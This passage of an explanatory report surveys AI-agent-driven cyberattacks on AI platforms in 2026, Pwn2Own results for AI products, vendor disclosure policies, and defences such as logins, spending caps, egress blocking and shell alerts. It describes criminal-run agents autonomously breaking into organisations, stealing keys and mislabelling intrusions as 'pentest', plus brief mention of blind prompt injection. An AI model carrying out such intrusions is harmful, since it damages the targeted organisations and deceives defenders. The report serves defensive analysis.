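Eight days later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a calmer account. It had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, and some had broken into systems or put services out of action. But it said the flaws and tools were familiar, and that attackers had become faster and more persistent at low cost, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that most of the weaknesses were problems organisations had let build up over years, rather than known, unpatched flaws. The NCSC stressed that AI had not made established security measures obsolete, and that basic good practice now mattered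 even more.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Google also wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems. Google's threshold concerns how much of the work a person still does, while the NCSC asked whether the attacks used anything new. The exploit_agent system is therefore a milestone for Google, but more of the same for the NCSC because it attacks flaws that already have patches.

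They differ more about the future. In a forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, not by creating new kinds of attack. It took the same view in its annual report this autumn, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Not everyone at Google is alarmed either. Rohit Nambiar of its threat intelligence group told iTnews that the ARTEX attacks were a warning shot from "skids", unskilled attackers who run other people's tools, and that there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved.

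The NCSC's description fits most of the cases so far. Unit 42's ten breaches, for example, came mostly through weak credentials, login bypasses and old CVEs. The MONAI Label case makes the NCSC's forecast look a little too optimistic, though it doesn't contradict the description, which covered incidents reported in Britain. The flaw in MONAI Label was an old kind of mistake that any careful reviewer could have found, but apparently none had. The agents found it in 11 minutes. If much open-source AI software contains similar mistakes, agents could find many unknown flaws without inventing new techniques.

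### Patience for unimportant targets

McCarthy and Ramati call the broad ARTEX campaigns "seemingly opportunistic". One campaign, which they named ARTEX-Harvester, reached more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. It used a different home or internet-provider IP address for almost every request, including more than 220 addresses against a single target. The operator tried stolen credentials, open storage, public sign-up pages and login systems. In one organisation, a stolen login to its code store led the agents to its cloud secrets, and a separate stolen token gave them control of its Kubernetes cluster. The agents made little attempt to hide, and labelled much of their work "pentest".

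Nothing suggests that the operator had studied these organisations beforehand, yet they received the sustained effort that attackers used to reserve for targets they had a reason to choose. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems explains that skilled attackers were scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and everyone else got automated scans. Computing time is cheap, so an agent can search an obscure company's old interfaces, forgotten web addresses and code history as thoroughly as a bank's.

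An attack from early 2026 supports this account. A Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls. When a target was well defended, the attacker "simply moved on to softer targets", according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. Opportunists have always behaved this way, but the Cairn agents kept working on one university database for 16 hours.

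Suppose the insurance company has left a test copy of Langflow online at an address it never published. A scanner would try the known Langflow flaws and stop if they failed. An agent might go on to guess passwords using the staff names on the company's website, then look for a flaw in a small program that someone in the claims department wrote years ago. Public scanners have no check for that program, and this used to protect it reasonably well.

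AI agents blur the distinction between opportunistic and adversarial discovery. Studying a product used to take a lot of effort, so attackers who did it had presumably chosen that product. In the MONAI Label attack, the agents found a flaw before anyone else had reported it, which is one of the clearest signs of adversarial discovery. But the operator had given them a list of university addresses and apparently had no interest in AI software. An attacker's knowledge of a product's internals is also weaker evidence that they chose it, because the agent may have read the source code a minute earlier or the model may have learned it in training.

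What attackers target and steal is still informative about them, because the person who sets the goal usually makes both choices. Agents even make these choices easier to observe, since their operators have to write the goal down. The orders in Amazon's ARTEX records are better evidence that attackers wanted AI platforms than any pattern of greetings sent to a decoy. But the agents in that campaign, which most clearly targeted AI platforms, relied on default passwords and known flaws. A different campaign found a new flaw in AI software.

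Attackers who use agents also have a practical reason to prefer AI platforms. In September Google named the cost of good models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, and a stolen gateway key removes that barrier. Clubic reports that Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against all other technology rose by 80%. The third quarter began in July, the month ARTEX appeared. The timing suggests a link, but the total doesn't separate agents from ordinary scanners, and one persistent agent can make thousands of attempts. The total would also rise if Amazon had put out more decoys that imitate AI software.

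Attackers' time still limits what they can do with the results. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes a US company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands, only for the attackers to ask it to wait until they had capacity.

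## How defenders look for flaws and which measures the evidence supports

Researchers who look for flaws to get them fixed also use AI agents, and they now report flaws faster than many vendors can repair them.

### AI products at Pwn2Own

The most public part of this search is the Pwn2Own contest. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) runs the contest and also buys flaws from researchers all year. Contestants attack current versions of products in their default settings, and ZDI reports the flaws to the vendors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026), vendors then have 90 days to release a patch before ZDI publishes the details.

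The first AI category, in 2025, included six products, and routine maintenance would have prevented some of the successful attacks. Trend Micro (2025) reports that the attack on Chroma used material that its developers had accidentally left in the product. An attack on the database Redis exploited its outdated copy of the scripting language Lua. Several teams attacked Nvidia's Triton with flaws that Nvidia already knew about and was still patching.

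For 2026, the organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin split the AI category into AI databases, coding agents, local inference and Nvidia products (Childs, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, 2026). Contestants attempted ten of the 13 listed products, and only Oracle's AI database survived (TrendAI, *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). The table leaves out the coding agents and uses OpenNET's tally (*На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов*, 2026).

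| Product | Successful attacks, Berlin 2026 | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | 2 | $75,000 |
| LiteLLM | 3 | $65,750 |
| LM Studio, which runs models on a personal computer | 2 | $60,000 |
| Nvidia Megatron Bridge, which converts model files | 4 | $42,500 |
| Ollama | 1 | $28,000 |
| Chroma | 1 | $20,000 |

Contestants earned about $291,000 for attacks on AI software, or 22% of the prize money. A single attack on VMware's ESX, which runs virtual machines, earned $200,000, so the organisers still pay much less for attacks on AI software than for attacks on the systems it runs on.

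A team called Out Of Bounds broke into Ollama, which nobody had attempted in 2025. The team used two flaws, one of which was already known but unpatched. Strangers can already use the models on many exposed Ollama servers, but TrendAI notes that this attack would also have given them control of the machine itself.

The results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) show that 11 attacks on AI products worked on the contest's first day, and three of them relied on flaws that were already known. Contestants dislike these "collisions" because they reduce the prize. They are also a warning to everyone else, because a criminal could also find a flaw that two teams found independently.

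On the first day of the Cork contest in October, contestants again hacked LiteLLM, along with OpenAI's Codex and the Oracle database that had held out in May (Muncaster, 2026, *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*). The whole event produced 98 previously unknown flaws (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*), compared with 47 in Berlin. The Cork contest also covered phones, printers and smart-home devices, so the higher total isn't a sign that AI software got worse.

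### What 35 cases can show

Girnus and colleagues also looked at 35 AI-related flaws that researchers had submitted to ZDI. Fifteen were in Nvidia's products and eight in Tencent's. ZDI rated eight of the 35 (23%) critical, compared with 11.1% of the scored AI flaws in the CVE register. The report concludes that flaws from this kind of research "represent the cutting edge of adversarial interest".

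The difference in severity is probably not due to chance alone. In a random draw of 35 flaws from a register in which 11.1% were critical, about four would be critical on average, and eight or more would be critical only about 3.5% of the time. But with only 35 flaws, each one moves the observed rate by almost three percentage points, and a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from 12% to 39%.

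The cases may not be independent either. At least two of Tencent's flaws, in its Hunyuan image and video models, are unsafe deserialization bugs with a severity score of 9.8, and one researcher may have found both by looking for the same mistake. Counting them as a single finding leaves seven critical flaws in 34, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time. People who sell flaws also have a reason to look for serious ones, which tend to pay best.

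The sample shows that AI products contain critical flaws that outsiders can find and sell. It can't be used to rank vendors or to reliably estimate the rate of critical flaws in AI software. It also isn't evidence of what criminals want, because the people in the sample were selling to a defender.

### More reports than people to read them

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, saw valid AI-related reports rise by 210% in the year to June 2025. *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* (Bozdemir, 2025) adds that the number of researchers working on AI products doubled. Valid reports per researcher therefore rose by about 55%. HackerOne gives no absolute numbers, and it sells a tool for handling the backlog of reports.

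By 2026 the backlog had become a problem for the programmes themselves. Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that newly disclosed flaws of all kinds rose by 18.5% in the first quarter and another 36% in the second, or 61% in half a year, and attributes the rise to the use of AI agents in research. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty paused submissions, Pwn2Own turned applicants away for the first time, and NIST, the US agency behind the National Vulnerability Database, no longer added details to every CVE entry.

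Attackers have used very few of the flaws that AI helped to find. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026 and evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic's Project Glasswing turned more than 23,000 findings into 126 published entries, with one confirmed attack. Perhaps attackers don't want these flaws, or perhaps defenders repaired them in time, in which case the search is working. Attackers may also use more of them later, since they sometimes take months to use a flaw.

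Evidence that the engines' own developers fuzz them routinely is harder to find. Google fuzzed TensorFlow in 2021, but outsiders carried out the well-documented searches for flaws in vLLM and SGLang, such as X41's audit and the GRIEF tests. GRIEF needed one GPU and eight hours per engine, so a developer could run something like it before each release.

### How vendors receive reports

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists as selling AI products. The paper classed 115 (44%) as silent, because their policies don't mention AI, and 103 (39%) as restrictive. The other 46 say which AI problems they accept reports about.

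The "restrictive" group includes companies with no way to report any flaw, as well as those that refuse AI reports. Of the 264 companies, 96 had no reporting channel. If all 96 are in the restrictive group, only seven companies in it had a channel and refused AI reports.

Disclosure policies that don't mention AI are also a less serious problem for AI platforms, because most of the flaws in gateways and engines are conventional. A vendor with such a policy can still accept a report of missing authentication. Even among policies that do cover AI, 90% accept problems described in traditional security terms, but only 27% accept jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

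The 36% with no channel are more worrying. The share rises to 68% among data science and machine-learning platforms, although Piao and colleagues note that many of those products are harder to reach from the internet. Researchers also need to know that a company won't sue them. Two thirds of the policies that mention AI promise this, compared with 18% of the others. The study dates from 2025, and its list of commercial vendors probably leaves out volunteer projects like Starlette.

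### Slow repairs

A vendor can accept a report and still take months to act on it. In January 2026, the security company Tenable told Langflow's maintainers about CVE-2026-5027, which let an attacker write files anywhere on the server. The fix probably took four months at most, because it is in version 1.9.0, and the next version, 1.9.1, contains a repair that Langflow made in April. The Stack (2026) reports that it took six months, but that article dates from June, less than six months after Tenable's report. Careful operators probably had the fix about three weeks before VulnCheck first saw an intruder use the flaw.

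Starlette's maintainers took 16 days longer to fix their flaw than the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) allows, but they are unpaid. Langflow's maintainers have less of an excuse, since IBM bought the company behind the project in 2025.

TrendAI (2026) says vendors are "increasingly neglecting" to patch the flaws that ZDI reports to them. This may well be true, but the announcement gives no figures, and TrendAI sells protection that covers those flaws until patches arrive.

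### Logins from the start

No published study seems to have compared break-ins at similar companies with and without a particular protective measure. The support for each measure comes from attack steps that researchers observed and a judgement about whether the measure would have interrupted them. Logins and limits on keys have the most supporting observations and cost the least.

Attackers had compromised nearly half of the 98 open chat servers that Cybernews examined, and the intruder at NEAR AI used a function that an administrator's password would have protected. A login also protects data that anyone could otherwise read without an exploit. Moneycab's *KI-Angriffe treffen im ersten Halbjahr 2026 nicht das Modell, sondern sein Umfeld* summarises a TrendAI scan of 1,467 exposed MCP servers, at least three of which gave strangers access to patient data.

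The default setting matters because the person who installs an AI tool often isn't the one who would secure it. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack that teams put tools like Langflow on public addresses for demonstrations, and then nobody is responsible for patching them. Wiz advises operators to treat any server on the internet without a login as already compromised.

It is hard to estimate how many break-ins software makers would prevent by requiring a login by default. HackerOne cites IBM's finding that 97% of AI-related incidents involved inadequate access controls, but we can't calculate the benefit without knowing how many companies with equally poor controls had no incident. Flowise and Langflow ship without a login, but Intruder found few open instances, so many operators do turn one on.

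Requiring a login takes little effort, though Ollama's operators have to add one by putting a proxy in front of it. Developers can still get the default wrong, as LiteLLM did by printing an example key in its setup guide. Generating a random key at installation would avoid that. A login requirement would not have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM's failed-token handling or Langflow's public workflows, because the flaws were in how the platforms determined who needed to log in. It also would not have kept out the October intruders who had valid credentials.

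### Narrow keys with spending caps

Stolen keys led to large bills because they allowed far more than their owners needed. Of the two keys that Wiz traced, the restricted one took longer to show heavy use, but two keys are weak evidence.

A spending cap limits the use of a stolen provider key only if the provider enforces it. LiteLLM can limit spending on the virtual keys it issues, but a thief who takes the provider's key from the gateway can call the provider directly and avoid those limits.

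The sums in this example are invented. The insurance company's gateway holds one key for each of five providers, and four applications share them equally. The company normally spends $400 a day with provider A and $1,000 a day with all five together. A thief can spend $1,000 an hour with each key, and the company takes 20 hours to notice the theft and revoke the keys. A thief who steals all five keys can therefore run up 5 × $1,000 × 20 = $100,000 in charges.

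Suppose the company has each provider cap the company's key at twice the normal daily spending, for a total of $2,000 a day across all five. Twenty hours can span two days, so the loss is at most $4,000. The company then gives every application its own key with every provider, 20 keys in all, and divides the caps equally among them.

| What the thief gets | One uncapped key per provider | Capped keys | Capped keys, separate for each application |
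|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the gateway | $100,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| One key for provider A | $20,000 | $1,600 | $400 |

Caps prevent most of the loss in the first row, however fast the thief spends. That matters because the thief in Google's case spent more than a hundred times as fast as the one here. Separate keys help when a single key leaks, for instance through a log, and they let the company revoke that key without cutting off the other three applications. They make no difference when one gateway stores them all.

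The caps can also interrupt the company's own work. At $1,000 an hour, the thief reaches provider A's $800 limit in 48 minutes, and after that the company's own requests fail until the next day. The clerks would lose their assistant, though the failures would probably expose the theft long before the 20 hours were up. A company whose use varies a lot would need higher caps, which would protect it less.

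Spending caps limit the bill, but they don't protect the prompts or database logins in a gateway or help against extortion. Wiz says outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks combining the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws.

### Blocked outbound traffic

Many of the observed attacks needed the server to contact an outside address. The altered RAGFlow server sent new provider keys to its attackers, exploiting Ollama's memory flaw required uploading a model to the attacker's registry, and most miners had to download a program first. A rule that lets a server reach only a short list of addresses would have blocked these steps.

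A gateway is the easiest place to apply such a rule because it needs to connect to little more than its providers, its database and any tool servers. An agent that browses the web needs to connect to almost everything. An inference engine falls in between, and its operator has to open the rule whenever it fetches a new model. The main drawback is the time spent maintaining the list and finding out why something has stopped working.

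How well a limit on outbound connections works depends on its details. In the blind prompt injections that Wiz recorded, the attackers learned that a server was vulnerable when it looked up a host name, which a firewall that filters only web connections would allow. They then fetched their program from Pastebin, a public site for sharing text. PoeLLM read its instructions from GitHub, which many companies would have on their list of permitted sites.

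The credential thief in the Luxembourg study would have bypassed the block, and more attackers will presumably copy the thief's method if more companies adopt the block. No one seems to have measured how many thefts it prevents.

### Isolation between customers

The breach at Railway and the first one at Zeabur both began when an attacker got out of one customer's space. Contest results also suggest caution about relying on containers alone. Contestants broke Nvidia's Container Toolkit in 2025 and again in two of three attempts at Berlin in 2026. TrendAI points out that an attacker needs access to a container before using such a flaw. On a shared platform, any customer may have that access.

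Giving each customer a separate virtual machine is stronger because the machines don't share an operating system, but it costs more, especially if each one needs its own GPU that sits idle for much of the day. For the cache, separate salts are enough. This is the only measure here that has been tested in the laboratory, and the tests measured both the leak and the savings operators lose by closing it. Nobody has counted real prompt thefts through a cache, so the benefit in practice is unknown and may be small.

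Isolation doesn't help once an intruder controls the system that manages the customers, as in Zeabur's October breach.

### Alerts when an AI server starts a shell

An alert when a gateway opens a command shell would have caught the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft described, whichever flaw the intruder used. Wiz watched an attack on its decoy that would have been hard to notice without such an alert. The attackers' program made LiteLLM's connection test appear to succeed, started a miner, and deleted its files from the disk while the miner kept running in memory, so checking the test result or scanning the disk would have revealed little.

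The alert works less well on software that routinely runs code. Langflow and coding agents start programs all day, and even LiteLLM's connection test does so legitimately, so defenders have to learn what is normal on each server. Wiz, which sells a product of this kind, doesn't report how many false alarms it raises.

The attacks through MLflow's webhook and LiteLLM's key check did not need a shell. Someone also has to respond to an alert. When a theft takes under two minutes, as one did on Microsoft's cloud, the alert is mostly useful as a prompt for the owner to revoke the keys.

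### Patching from the code fix

Companies that wait for a CVE entry will respond to some flaws too late. The first attack on Marimo came before the flaw had an entry, and NIST's decision to leave some entries without details will make the register less useful for warning companies. Wiz therefore advises them to follow the software projects directly and to patch as if attackers already had a working exploit.

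Someone has to keep track of new flaws, which takes perhaps a few minutes a day for one gateway and one agent builder. But with new flaws rising as fast as Beazley reports, no company can do this for all its software. It makes most sense for the few AI servers that strangers can reach, and only after the company has caught up on old updates. In TrendAI's research, more than 70% of the exploits that criminals asked for on underground markets targeted flaws over two years old. Moneycab reports that only a handful of 12,461 exposed Ollama servers ran the newest version.

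Early patching would not have helped Railway or the university running MONAI Label, because attackers exploited the flaws in their systems before a fix existed. Nobody has compared break-ins at companies that patch as soon as a fix appears in the code with break-ins at companies that wait for the CVE entry.

Fast updating also carries a risk, since a company that installs every new release at once may install a malicious one. Both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases were available for less than two hours. A company that waited three hours before installing each release would have avoided them. It could still have patched Langflow and LMDeploy many hours before the first recorded attacks, provided that a corrected version came out with the advisory. The first attack on PraisonAI came in under four hours, so its operators would have had less than an hour left to update. Three hours may not be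 enough next time, because the March malware was noticed when it crashed, and malware that doesn't crash may take longer to detect.
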